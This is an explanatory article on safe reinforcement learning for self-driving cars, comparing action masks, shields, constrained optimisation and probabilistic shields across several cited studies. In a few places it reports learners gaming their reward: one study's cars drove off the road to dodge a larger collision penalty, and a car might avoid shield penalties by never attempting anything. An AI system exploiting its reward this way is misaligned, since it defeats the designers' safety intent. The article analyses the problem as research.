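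These results are of limited use for deciding which method a car should use. Three of the five algorithms used continuous actions, for which the researchers had to devise a new form of masking that works only when the safe set is roughly box-shaped. They found masking effective and easy to implement with discrete actions. They also expect their results to carry over to real systems, because engineers often use simplified models of those too. That seems optimistic for traffic, since neither task includes other road users. A random safe action does a drone little harm, but a car that leaves the motorway at random confuses its passenger and lengthens the journey. The finding about the penalty is more likely to transfer, because it concerns how a learner uses feedback rather than how a drone flies. However, the researchers warn that a learner could exploit a badly tuned penalty. For example,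 a car might avoid the penalty by never attempting anything the shield could reject.

### Masks in simulated traffic

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) tested masking at an intersection without signs or signals. The simulated car started from a standstill and had four actions: wait, or go with an acceleration of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s². Before each choice, the software predicted where every vehicle would be until the car had completed its turn. It assumed other vehicles would hold their speed, and it surrounded each with a margin that started at 2 m and grew with time. If the car's predicted path at a given acceleration overlapped a margin, the mask removed that acceleration.

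Isele and colleagues trained one network to keep as far from other vehicles as possible and another to make them brake as little as possible, using 20,000 simulated crossings for each. They recorded no collisions during training. The first network also drove better as it learned. Crossings that came within 10 m of another vehicle had largely disappeared after about 7,000 runs, and many more had a clearance of around 20 m. This network also learned when to be more cautious than the mask required. In light traffic it often let a car pass even though the mask would have allowed it to go, but in heavy traffic it tended to take the first opening.

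Removing unsafe actions is easier at an intersection than on the motorway, because a car standing at an intersection can always wait. A car travelling at 25 m/s towards a stationary queue has no such fallback and can run out of acceptable actions.

The lane-changing study by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff used the set-based prediction described earlier to handle moving traffic. The mask removed any lane change that could bring the car into a region another vehicle might lawfully reach. According to Delavari and colleagues, adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, took over when no action passed the safety check. The masked car learned substantially faster than one that explored without a mask, plausibly because it did not spend training time on crashes.

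Two studies from June 2026 apply hard rules to motorway driving. Rieder and colleagues built a shield that keeps at least 20 m between cars and allows no risk of breaking that rule. Their car can change lane left or right, accelerate, brake or carry on. They mainly wanted to make the shield readable. A shield is usually a huge lookup table, and theirs had 232,216 entries with three lanes and variable speed. They converted it into decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions. One tree sorts situations by how many actions remain acceptable, and further trees show which ones. In the three-lane case, the first tree had 57 nodes and the others averaged 45. Computing the shield took at most 50 seconds on a laptop.

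The software can use the trees to explain why the car may not hold its speed. In one example, an obstacle is 4 m ahead, and the tree shows that only braking is acceptable at less than 5 m. A third diagram shows that if the car held its speed, the gap would be 2 m after one step, and even braking would then be too late. These explanations make it much easier for an engineer to find a mistake in the rules, but they don't show that the rules suit a real road.

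Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, use a safe distance that varies with speed, braking ability and reaction time. The software checks the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind, both in the car's own lane and in the next lane. Each of these four gaps is either long enough or too short, which gives 16 combinations, and a table lists the permitted actions for each. For example, if only the gap ahead is too short, the car may slow down or change lane. If the gap behind is too short, it is not allowed to slow down.

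Yan and colleagues train up to 11 networks, whereas an ordinary mask would take the best accepted action from a single network. The first network chooses among all four actions (faster, slower, hold speed and change lane). If the table rejects its choice, the software switches to a network trained without that action, and if necessary to one trained without two actions. This is meant to avoid the jolts that can occur when control passes from a learned policy to a completely different controller. They report that their method was substantially safer and more efficient than the methods they compared it with.

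Each network's update takes the maximum over its own reduced list of actions, even when the actions acceptable in the next state are different. A network trained without lane changes therefore estimates the value of every state as if the car could never change lanes again, although a gap may open a second later. A single masked network avoids this problem by applying the mask to the next state.

### What "zero collisions" depends on

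Isele and colleagues counted no collisions in 20,000 simulated crossings, but they did not prove that their car could not crash. Even if the crossings had been independent trials of one fixed policy, that result would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision rate of up to about one in 6,700. A car making ten such crossings a day would make 6,700 of them in less than two years. The simulated drivers also followed a standard model in which a vehicle slows down for one ahead of it, so they could brake to avoid some collisions that the car would otherwise have caused.

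The paper gives a loose mathematical bound on the chance that any one vehicle leaves its predicted margin. In the worked example, which assumes that other drivers act to protect themselves, the bound is about 0.9 per cent. Leaving the margin need not cause a crash, but a bound of this size does not guarantee zero collisions.

In the drone benchmark, all the shielded learners stayed safe, while the unshielded ones kept breaking the safety limits even after they had stopped improving. The simulator drew its random disturbances from the same bounded range that the safety check assumed, so the proof guaranteed zero violations unless the program contained an error. The experiment therefore confirms that the software works as designed, but it doesn't test whether the design's assumptions hold in the real world.

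Two cars 20 m apart at 25 m/s satisfy the 20 m rule. With the same worst-case braking and response as in the 58 m example, they collide after about 2.6 seconds, with the rear car travelling about 13 m/s (48 km/h) faster than the front one. If both cars can brake at 8 m/s², a gap of 16 m is enough. A shield that enforces the 20 m rule can therefore be adequate or dangerous, depending on the brakes and the road surface, though it is described as permitting zero risk in both cases.

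Another weakness is that the last row of the 16-row table used by Yan and colleagues marks "hold speed" as safe even though all four gaps are too short. By the paper's definition, a gap that is too short means the car may hit the one in front if that car brakes hard, so holding speed is better understood as the least bad choice. A count of how often the car chose an action marked safe would include these cases and overstate how often it acted safely.

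The software can also be wrong about where the other cars are. Yan and colleagues took every vehicle's position and speed directly from the simulator instead of from cameras or radar. Krasowski and colleagues say the guarantee requires measurements that are correct within known limits, so someone has to verify the perception software too. A 2 m margin covers small errors in a car's measured position, but it doesn't help with a motorcycle that the sensors have missed, because the check will treat the lane as empty and allow the lane change.

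A mask based on a reasonable model still prevents many of the crashes that unmasked learners have in training. But a claim of zero collisions should be reported with the model's assumptions, especially the braking rates, the measurement quality and the expected behaviour of other drivers.

### Does the car come to depend on its mask?

There is good reason to think so, and the policy-gradient example shows how the dependence arises. The update did not change the left lane's score, and repeating the situation any number of times will not change it.

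Neural networks may make this problem worse. A network uses the same parameters for every situation, so what it learns in one affects its scores in others. A car that has been rewarded for changing lanes in open traffic, but has never done so with a fast car approaching, will probably give lane changes high scores in both situations.

This matters mainly when the mask fails or engineers adjust it. Suppose they decide that the 58 m following distance is too cautious and reduce it to 45 m. The policy can now change lanes into gaps of between 45 and 58 m, which it has never tried. Its preference for these lane changes may be strong, but it comes from other situations. Even a well-justified relaxation of the mask therefore requires further training, with as much care as before.

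The penalty for triggering the shield is one remedy, because it teaches the car that a proposed action was bad without letting the car carry it out. Recording both the proposed action and the action taken, an option proposed by Alshiekh and others, does the same and also lets the car learn from what it actually did. In the drone experiments, the penalty reduced how often the shield had to step in, which suggests that the policy depended on it less. But the shield is still necessary if even one in a thousand of the policy's proposals is dangerous.

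Krasowski and colleagues suggest that telling the learner how much the mask has narrowed its choices might make it more aware of the mask. They also concede that an unshielded learner may understand its surroundings better because it has experienced unsafe actions. To test how much a car depends on the mask, engineers can train it in a simulator with the mask on, then switch the mask off and count the collisions over the same set of scenarios. The result would show how much of the safety comes from the policy and how much from the mask, which anyone planning for a mask failure needs to know.

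### The cost in speed and progress

A mask can speed up learning by leaving fewer actions to try. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, shielded learners performed better at the start and improved about as fast as unshielded ones or faster. Their survey cites a 2021 study of adaptive cruise control in which masking learned slightly faster than projection.

The experiments by Delavari and colleagues are a useful counterexample. They trained a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, to follow a route using 11 steering positions and two throttle settings. Their mask removes any steering position more than two steps from the current one so that the car cannot jerk the wheel, and does not take collisions into account. They compared it with the full list, a fixed list of five positions, and "relative" lists in which each action turns the wheel slightly from its current position. The first column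 of results gives the number of training steps needed to reach 60 per cent of the best reward that any method achieved.

| Steering actions | Training steps | Success, straight routes | Success, one turn | Success, full route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative, narrow range | 1.02 million | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| Fixed list of five | 1.41 million | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Relative, wide range | 1.66 million | 40% | 50% | 40% |
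| Full list | 1.88 million | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Mask | 2.75 million | 100% | 25% | 100% |

The masked car was the slowest of the five to learn, needing 46 per cent more steps than the car with the full list, which undermines any general claim that removing actions makes learning faster. In testing, it did best on straight roads, tied with a car using one of the relative lists, and worst on routes with a single turn. These test results come from 20 drives per method on the straight and one-turn routes and only five on the full route, so the differences could be partly luck.

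This kind of mask could also make driving less safe. With it, moving from one end of the steering range to the other takes at least five decisions. This keeps the ride smooth, but the mask may remove the action needed to swerve suddenly around a child. The vehicle should be able to override a filter designed for comfort in an emergency.

Masks that check for collisions can delay the car because they also reject some safe actions. Isele and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may be suboptimal for this reason. Training for larger clearances also increased the number of timeouts, in which the car failed to cross within 20 seconds. A heavier penalty for timeouts changed how often they occurred, but too heavy a penalty disrupted learning.

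Their timeouts understate the delay because the 20-second clock started only when the mask first accepted a way across, which left out the time the car spent waiting for that moment. For a passenger or the driver behind, the wait begins when the car reaches the junction. A fair measure of the delay a mask causes would start the clock there and compare the result with that of a careful human driver in the same traffic.

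Learning can recover some of the lost time. Isele and colleagues compared their trained networks with a simple rule that crossed whenever the prediction showed a large enough fixed margin. The rule performed much worse at every margin they chose, because a margin that suits an empty road leaves the car waiting indefinitely on a busy one. The networks had learned to adjust to the traffic, but no amount of learning lets them use an opening that the mask excludes.

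The length of the action list also affects progress. Krasowski and colleagues describe a 2022 driving study by Wang in which a car with a discrete mask reached its goal less often than one with continuous projection. They suspect the cause was more the list, which had only three actions, than the masking itself. Rejecting a single action removes a third of the car's options. Adding a fourth, such as slowing down gently to let a faster car pass before changing lane, could leave the car a safe option when the mask rejects the others.

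## Allowing a small, limited risk

An action mask must either allow or forbid each action, but in traffic an action is often only probably safe. Suppose the software estimates that the car approaching the queue will keep to its safety rules with probability 0.99 if it brakes, 0.6 if it moves to the left lane and 0.95 if it takes the exit. These figures are invented, and breaking a rule here means something like coming too close to another vehicle, which usually doesn't end in a crash. A check that allows only actions certain to keep to the rules rejects all three. A check that rejects only actions certain to break a rule accepts all three, although the lane change is forty times as likely as braking to break one.

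Set-based prediction assumes that other drivers obey the law, which lets it verify some actions as certainly safe. Without such an assumption, few actions may pass. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classical shield blocks every action with any chance of leading to a bad state later, and so may block most actions.

The alternative is to let the car take a limited amount of risk. Engineers then have to decide what the limit applies to and how the software can enforce it while the car is still learning.

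### A limit on expected cost

The usual way to state such a limit is a constrained Markov decision process. It adds two things to the ordinary Markov decision process: a cost c, which the software records separately from the reward at each step, and a limit d. The aim is to

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] while keeping E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

If each violation has a cost of 1 and later costs are not discounted (γ = 1), the second sum is the expected number of violations per trip. A limit of 0.1 then allows one violation in ten trips on average.

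Many driving studies instead subtract a penalty for violations from the reward, and an engineer has to guess how large the penalty should be. With a constraint, the engineer states the limit and the software works out the penalty, which is called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. The software looks for the policy that maximises

J_r − λ(J_c − d),

where J_r is the expected reward and J_c the expected cost. It alternates between two steps:

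1. It holds λ fixed and improves the policy, counting each unit of cost as a loss of λ units of reward.
2. It compares the cost with the limit and replaces λ with λ + η(J_c − d), or with zero if the result is negative. The step size η sets how fast the price moves.

The price of a violation therefore rises for as long as the car exceeds the limit, and falls when the car is under it.

For the car approaching the queue, let the rewards be 1 for braking, 3 for the left lane and 2 for the exit. The expected cost of each action is its chance of breaking a rule, which is 0.01 for braking, 0.4 for the left lane and 0.05 for the exit. Let d be 0.1 and η be 2, and suppose the car takes the action with the highest reward after the penalty in each round.

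| Round | λ | Action taken | Expected cost | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Left lane | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | Left lane | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | Left lane | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | Left lane | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | Left lane | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | Exit | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 2.9 | Exit | 0.05 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 2.8 | Left lane | 0.40 | 3.4 |

After round 8 the car takes the exit for six rounds, changes lane for one, and repeats the cycle. Real learning software changes a policy gradually, so the switches are less abrupt, but the oscillation is a known problem. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* that oscillation can appear when the step sizes are badly chosen.

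### Why violations still happen during learning

The penalty rises only after the car has exceeded the limit. If each round in the example stands for 100 approaches to the queue, the car makes 500 lane changes before it first takes the exit, and about 200 of them break a rule. A larger step size would shorten this phase, but it can raise the penalty so much that the car only brakes.

The software also has to estimate the cost, and early estimates tend to be too low. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) tested simulated robots that had to reach a goal without touching obstacles. Early in training, the software underestimated the cost, and the robots exceeded the limit in both training and testing. The paper concludes that where costs are rare, this underestimation is a bigger problem than the way the robot explores.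 This is a concern for driving because crashes are rare, so a car has little data on how likely they are.

Another cause is specific to off-policy methods such as Q-learning. The constraint applies to the policy being evaluated, but the car collects its data with a different policy that explores more. Li, Kooij and Spaan note that the standard method does not ensure that the cost during data collection stays under d.

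### What an average limit can hide

In the repeating part of the example, the car takes the exit in six rounds out of seven and the left lane in one. Its average cost is (6 × 0.05 + 0.40) / 7 = 0.10, exactly the limit the engineers set. This policy gives the most reward possible within that limit, but each change to the left lane has a 40 per cent chance of breaking a rule.

A limit on average risk can allow a much higher risk in a rare situation. Suppose a car meets 1,000 different situations equally often and is limited to an average of one violation per 1,000 decisions. If its risk of a violation is 0.0005 in 999 situations and 0.5 in the last, perhaps a merge in fog, the average is just under 0.001. The car meets the limit even though it would commit a violation in about half of those merges.

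Engineers can apply the limit to something narrower than the average:

| The limit applies to | Condition | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all trips | Expected cost per trip is at most d | A few trips with many violations |
| Every trip | Total cost of each trip is at most d | The whole allowance goes on one dangerous minute |
| Every step | Chance of a violation is at most δ at each decision | Small risks add up over a long trip |

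The last row matters because small risks accumulate over many decisions. If a car makes 600 decisions in an hour, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in that hour is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent.

Crashes are counted in whole numbers, so limiting every trip to fewer than one crash allows no crashes at all, and the car must again be certain that it won't crash. Researchers therefore often limit the probability that a trip contains a violation.

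*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a small example to argue for limiting expected cost. The cost limit is 0.5, and the best policy picks one of two actions with equal probability, for an expected cost of exactly 0.5. A hard shield would block one of the two actions. A limit on each run would also rule out this policy, since one of its possible paths has a cost above 0.5. The example is a good reason to use expectations for maximising reward, but a passenger travels along only one path, and its cost may exceed the limit.

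Some methods combine limits. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) sets one constraint on short stretches of driving and another on long stretches, and identifies the states in which danger is imminent or already present. Li, Kooij and Spaan change how the average is calculated. For driving, their software estimates 25 levels of possible future cost and bases its cautious estimate on roughly the worst half, which gives bad outcomes more weight. This helps only with bad outcomes that the software has learned about from its data.

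### Constrained learning in simulated traffic

A penalty that adjusts itself should be most useful when traffic changes. In *A Modern Perspective on Safe Automated Driving for Different Traffic Dynamics*, Kamran, Simão and colleagues (2022) studied an automated car merging among drivers who were more or less likely to cooperate. They found that a reward function tuned for one kind of traffic might not produce the best behaviour in another. Constrained learning kept the car safe and efficient without retuning.

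The queue example shows how a fixed penalty can go wrong when traffic changes. Suppose engineers set the penalty at 3. The left lane then scores 3 − 3 × 0.4 = 1.8 and the exit scores 1.85, so the car takes the exit and breaks a rule in 5 approaches out of 100. If other drivers become more cooperative, and the risk of the lane change falls from 0.4 to 0.3, its score rises to 2.1. The car then changes lane every time, and violations rise to 30 in 100 even though the traffic is safer. A multiplier would rise to about 4 and bring the average back to the limit, but only if the car is still learning when the traffic changes, because freezing the policy also freezes the multiplier.

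Li, Yuan and colleagues combined a constraint with a shield for merging from a ramp. Their simulated car starts 80 m before a 70 m merge zone and chooses twice a second among five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or hold speed. It incurs a cost for collisions, unnecessary moves, and risky situations such as running out of ramp or finding the target lane occupied. Before each action, the shield predicts the car's path five steps ahead, assuming that other vehicles hold their speed, and replaces any action that fails this check. If a lane change would lead to a collision, for example, the car slows down instead.

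The cost limit lies between 0 and 0.1. It increases with the user's tolerance for risk and decreases with the density of the traffic. This makes the limit easy to adjust, but the drivers whom the car cuts in front of share the risk and cannot choose the limit.

The paper compares the combined method with three learning methods that have no constraint:

| Method | Merged, dense traffic | Collisions, dense | Collisions, medium | Average cost, dense | Time, dense |
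|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling DQN | 87.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 11.78 s |
| Discrete soft actor-critic | 94.5% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.44 | 11.59 s |
| PPO | 99.5% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.01 | 12.36 s |
| Constraint and shield | 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.02 | 11.87 s |

In dense traffic, plain PPO was as safe as the constrained car and merged slightly more often, though it took half a second longer. But the constrained car's collision rate stayed at or below 0.5 per cent at every density, while PPO's rose to 1.8 per cent in medium traffic. A conventional planner that generates and compares candidate paths merged about 1.4 seconds faster in dense traffic but had four times as many collisions. The printed formula for spacing the simulated vehicles puts the longest gaps in the "high density" setting. Merging took longest in that setting, so the error may be in the formula, but the density labels still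 need some caution.

None of these rates would be tolerable on a road. At 0.3 per cent, a car that merges twice a day would collide about every five and a half months. The paper also proves that the shield lowers expected cost, but the proof assumes that each replacement action leads to a safe state. That assumption may not hold when a car slows down on a short ramp with traffic behind it.

### Exploring within the limit

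Li, Kooij and Spaan tried to control the exploration itself. Their car has continuous control of steering and acceleration, so the method doesn't carry over directly to a short list of actions. While the estimated cost is under the limit d, the software tries changes to the car's action that might earn more reward. Once the cost is over the limit, it accepts only changes predicted to make neither reward nor cost worse. In both cases, it makes the change smaller if the full change would take the expected cost past d.

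They trained cars in SMARTS, a driving simulator, on three tasks: overtaking on a two-lane highway, and turning left at an intersection and at a T-junction without traffic lights. Training lasted 512,000 steps of a quarter of a second each, or about 36 hours of driving, followed by 2,000 test drives per task. The table compares their method with two earlier constrained methods, CAL and a version of ORAC, which explores optimistically without limiting the risk of that exploration. Unsafe events are collisions and driving off the road.

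| Task | Measure | CAL | ORAC | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Unsafe events in training | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| | Collisions in testing | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Intersection | Unsafe events in training | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| | Collisions in testing | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | Unsafe events in training | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |
| | Collisions in testing | 36 | 28 | 21 |

Compared with ORAC, the new method cut unsafe events in training by roughly half in overtaking and at the T-junction, and by more than two-thirds at the intersection. CAL had even fewer in all three tasks, but it had more collisions than the new method in testing. Which of these two methods is safer depends on whether the training takes place in a simulator or on a street. The differences could also be partly due to chance, because the researchers trained each driving policy only once. ORAC had few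 collisions in overtaking because the car ran out of time in 887 of its 2,000 drives.

The formal limit had little effect on these results. Each unsafe event counted as 10 and the limit was 0.01 per drive, which permits one event in 1,000 drives. The researchers deliberately made it that strict, knowing that the car would exceed it throughout training. During training at the intersection, the best car had an unsafe event about every two minutes. After training, it still had 14 collisions and road departures in 2,000 drives, seven times the permitted rate.

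The researchers report in their appendix that in earlier trials they penalized collisions more heavily than lesser offences, as many driving studies do. The cars learned to drive off the road, which carried a smaller penalty, instead of learning to avoid the collision. The final design therefore gives every unsafe event the same penalty of 10. This removed the loophole, but it also penalizes a wheel on the verge as heavily as a crash, even though a driver in an emergency should prefer the verge.

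### Weighting actions by their probability of safety

A constraint works through learning, so it restrains the car only gradually. A probabilistic shield acts on each decision from the start. In one design, the probabilistic logic shield that Yang and others proposed in 2023, engineers write the safety rules as a logic program. The program takes uncertain facts, such as a 0.4 probability that the left lane is occupied, and calculates the probability that each action is safe. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, give the rule for changing the policy:

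π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, b) π(b | s),

where the sum runs over all actions b. If every probability is 0 or 1, this is the formula for a mask.

The policy in the masking example gives braking a probability of 0.2, the left lane 0.5 and the exit 0.3. Multiplying these by each action's probability of being safe (0.99, 0.6 and 0.95) gives 0.198, 0.300 and 0.285. The sum, 0.783, is the probability that the original policy acts safely. Dividing each product by 0.783 gives new probabilities of about 0.25, 0.38 and 0.36.

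The left lane is still the most likely action, and the overall probability of safety has risen only from 0.78 to 0.83. This is because the rule is a form of Bayes' theorem. It gives each action's share of the trials that turned out safe, and an action that the policy picks often will make up many of those trials even if it frequently goes wrong. If the policy moved left 98 per cent of the time, the reweighted car would still do so about 97 per cent of the time.

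A threshold is blunter, since a shield that rejects every action with a probability of safety below 0.9 stops the car from choosing the left lane at all. A third method, used in *PROSH*, mixes the policy with the safest action until the expected cost fits a budget. With a budget of 0.10, the car follows its own policy about 43 per cent of the time and otherwise brakes.

| Shield | Brake | Left lane | Exit | Overall safety |
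|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Reweighting | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Mixing, budget 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

A threshold seems right for a car with three actions, one of them plainly bad, but it judges each action separately. Suppose the limit for a whole trip is a 10 per cent chance of a violation, and the shield accepts any action with a risk of up to 6 per cent. Two actions at 6 per cent carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.94², or 11.6 per cent. Heck and colleagues make the same objection to a common type of shield, the δ-shield, which compares the risk of each action with that of the safest one available. They add that δ is hard to tune and that these shields guarantee no overall level of safety.

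### Judging a whole manoeuvre

One-step checks can also approve the start of a lane change that the car cannot complete safely. Ascari and colleagues deal with this by shielding multi-step actions, called options. An option has a set of states in which it can start, a rule for choosing each small action along the way, and a probability of ending in each state it reaches. Once the car selects an option, it follows that option until the option ends.

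The safety of an option is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps. If a lane change has three steps with safety probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, the whole manoeuvre is safe with probability 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.85. Multiplying assumes that violations at different steps are independent once the path is known.

In traffic, nobody knows in advance which states the car will pass through, so the software learns the product from experience. The calculation is recursive:

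P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) × (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × P(safe | s′, o)) ].

Here o is the option, a is its next small action, s′ is the state that follows, and β(s′) is the probability that the option ends there. If the option ends, only the safety of the current step counts. If it continues, the software multiplies that by the safety of the remaining steps.

A component called a critic stores an estimate for each option, which the software corrects after each step. Suppose the estimate for a lane change is 0.80. The car completes a step that is 0.99 safe and reaches a state where the critic's estimate for the rest of the lane change is 0.70. The new target is 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.693, and the software lowers the estimate part of the way towards it. Ascari and colleagues prove that if every option ends within N steps, N exact applications of the formula lead to a single correct answer. This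 answer doesn't depend on how often the car selects each option, so engineers can train the critic beforehand on trips driven under any policy.

#### The school-hours test

They tested the method in LogiCity, a simplified city on a grid. The larger of two maps has 43 by 43 cells. A simulated car must travel from a fixed start to a fixed goal within 800 steps, and it earns a reward only on arrival. A military zone is always forbidden. A coin toss at the start of each trip determines whether it is school time. If it is, pedestrians occupy cells on the shortest route, and the only safe way to the goal is a long detour. The car can choose among four directions, and each choice takes it to the next intersection in that direction.

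The researchers trained each method for 500,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. With a critic that learned during the same training, the shielded car had 87 per cent fewer violations than a car with the same options and no shield, and 83 per cent fewer than a car that used a Lagrange multiplier. Those were the only two other methods that consistently learned to reach the goal. The car with an ordinary one-step logic shield also had few violations, but it never solved the task. With a critic trained in advance, violations fell almost to zero, though on a real road somebody would first have to collect the training trips safely.

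On a smaller map of 23 by 23 cells, the car had to repeat its previous move with probability 0.3, which imitates inertia. A car that starts braking next to a pedestrian may not stop in time. All the methods learned good routes on this map, which makes their safety easier to compare. Compared with the one-step shield, the new method reduced violations by 75 per cent while the critic was learning and by 98 per cent with a pretrained critic.

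In tuning runs on the large map, the researchers tried cost limits from 0 to 0.3 and several speeds for raising the multiplier. With a limit of zero and the slowest speed, the car reached the goal but still had about 817 violations. At the fastest speed, violations dropped to 206, but the car never reached the goal. The car also failed to learn the route on this map at every size of fixed penalty tried.

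These results support judging a manoeuvre as a whole, at least where the manoeuvres are simple, but they are much weaker evidence for reweighting. Ascari and colleagues assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors free of noise, so each step was either safe or unsafe. Under those conditions reweighting works much like a mask, and the difficulty with a lane change rated 0.6 hardly arises, except through the inertia on the small map.

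The rules also treat stopping as safe in every situation, which is reasonable on a grid but wrong on a motorway. The options were given in advance and each runs until the next intersection, but a real car would need to be able to abandon a manoeuvre when a child steps into the road. The proposed next step is a realistic driving simulator such as CARLA.

### What probabilistic shields can guarantee

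A classical shield guarantees safety and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of the usual kind can do both once the specification allows some risk.

Their proof also applies to driving. Suppose traffic sends a car to junction A or junction B with equal probability. At each junction, one action is safe and the other is certain to break a rule, and the limit for the trip is a 50 per cent chance of a violation. A policy that takes the bad action at only one junction meets the limit, but a policy that takes it at both is certain to break a rule. If the car proposes the bad action at A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at B. The shield is unsafe if it allows the bad action at both junctions, but if it blocks the action at either one, it interferes with a policy that takes the bad action only there and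 therefore meets the limit.

Heck and colleagues then examine alternative shields. A shield that assumes the worst about the paths a run did not take is safe, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a classical shield. Assuming the best about those paths produced a shield that blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. They also built shields that start out strict and use records of earlier runs to permit more over time. These remain safe throughout but can need a great many records. All the alternative shields require a model with the correct probability of every relevant outcome, which nobody has for motorway traffic.

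*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that requirement. The software uses earlier data to calculate a range for each unknown probability, and the shield must keep the car within its risk limit even if every true value is the worst in its range. Suppose 6 out of 1,000 recorded lane changes broke a rule. The observed rate is 0.6 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval reaches about 1.3 per cent, and the shield must use the higher figure. With 600 violations in 100,000 lane changes, the upper end falls to about 0.65 per cent, so the shield can permit more lane changes.

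The shield gives the car a violation budget, which starts at the permitted probability of a violation. Before each action, the policy must divide the remaining budget among the states that could follow. The worst-case expected budget after the action may not exceed the budget before it. The paper proves that the shield admits every policy that is safe for the whole range of probabilities, and no others.

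The budget makes this possible despite the impossibility proof. The policy has to declare in advance whether it will use its budget at junction A or junction B. Either choice is acceptable, and the shield can then block the bad action at the other junction without interfering with what the policy declared.

The guarantee holds with high confidence both during and after learning. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues stress that Lagrangian methods can't offer this at any time. The guarantee depends on data collected beforehand from the same environment, so a thousand lane changes in dry weather give no valid range for lane changes on ice. Hazards that the car must discover for itself need a different method.

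*PROSH* needs no model of the traffic, because its shield relies on a learned critic that estimates the lowest cost achievable after each action. *PROSH* proves a limit on the expected cost during training, but the limit loosens as the critic's error grows. In the mixing example, suppose the critic estimates the risk of the lane change at 0.1 when it is really 0.4. The estimated cost of the original policy is then about 0.07, which is under the budget of 0.10, so the shield changes nothing, even though the true cost is 0.22, more than twice the budget.

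## Time pressure and the fallback action

Every safety check takes time to compute, and the car keeps moving during that time. Even a correct answer is useless if it arrives when the car no longer has room to act on it.

Time pressure can mean two things in driving. One is a physical deadline, after which an action is impossible. The other is the wish to arrive sooner, which can make an action more attractive but doesn't change the car's stopping distance. A passenger who is late for a meeting can still sit behind a slow lorry for ten minutes, whereas a stationary queue 150 m ahead leaves the software only seconds to act. Because of such deadlines, a car needs a fallback action, prepared in advance for when time runs out or nothing else passes the check.

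### How long each action remains available

In the motorway example, the car is travelling at 25 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 25² / (2 × 4) = 78 m to stop. That leaves 72 m of the original 150 m, which the car covers in 2.9 s, so it must start braking by then. If the brakes take 0.5 s to respond, the software has to decide within about 2.4 s. For a distance D, a speed v, a deceleration b and a delay ρ, the deadline is

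latest decision = (D − v² / 2b) / v − ρ.

The other actions have deadlines too. The table assumes that the car holds its speed until it acts, and that the last point where it can turn onto the exit ramp is 50 m ahead.

| Action | Must begin within | Software must decide within |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the left lane without slowing | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Take the exit ramp | 2.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 2.9 s | 2.4 s |
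| Brake at 8 m/s² | 4.4 s | 3.9 s |

After 1.5 s of deliberation, the car can only brake. After 2.4 s it can only brake hard, and after 3.9 s braking can reduce the impact but cannot prevent it. If the software takes 4.5 s to decide, the car has 25 m left when the brakes take effect, and it hits the queue at 15 m/s (54 km/h).

These deadlines are the latest possible ones, since traffic can rule out an action sooner. For example, a fast car that pulls alongside in the left lane prevents the lane change even if time remains before the deadline.

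The car can also gain time by slowing down while the software is still deciding. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² for the first two seconds, the latest moment to start braking at 4 m/s² moves from 2.9 s to about 4.3 s. This has little downside when the road behind is clear, but it makes the lane change harder because a slower car needs a longer gap in front of the traffic coming up behind it.

### Keeping a fallback ready

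The safest way to meet a deadline is to solve the emergency before it happens. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, do this by attaching an escape to every stretch of driving. Their deadline is the "time-to-react", the longest time for which the car can follow its planned path while the software can still guarantee an escape without a collision. The method has five steps:

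1. An ordinary planner proposes a path based on what other drivers will most likely do.
2. The software uses set-based prediction to find the time-to-react along that path.
3. It plans an emergency path that starts at that point. It tries braking first, and considers a swerve into a neighbouring lane only if braking is not enough. The emergency path must end in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill.
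4. It joins the first part of the proposed path to the emergency path. The car may drive the combination only if both parts pass the check.
5. While the car drives the first part, the software repeats the process. If it finds a new verified combination, the car switches to it. Otherwise, the car carries on with the old one, including its emergency ending.

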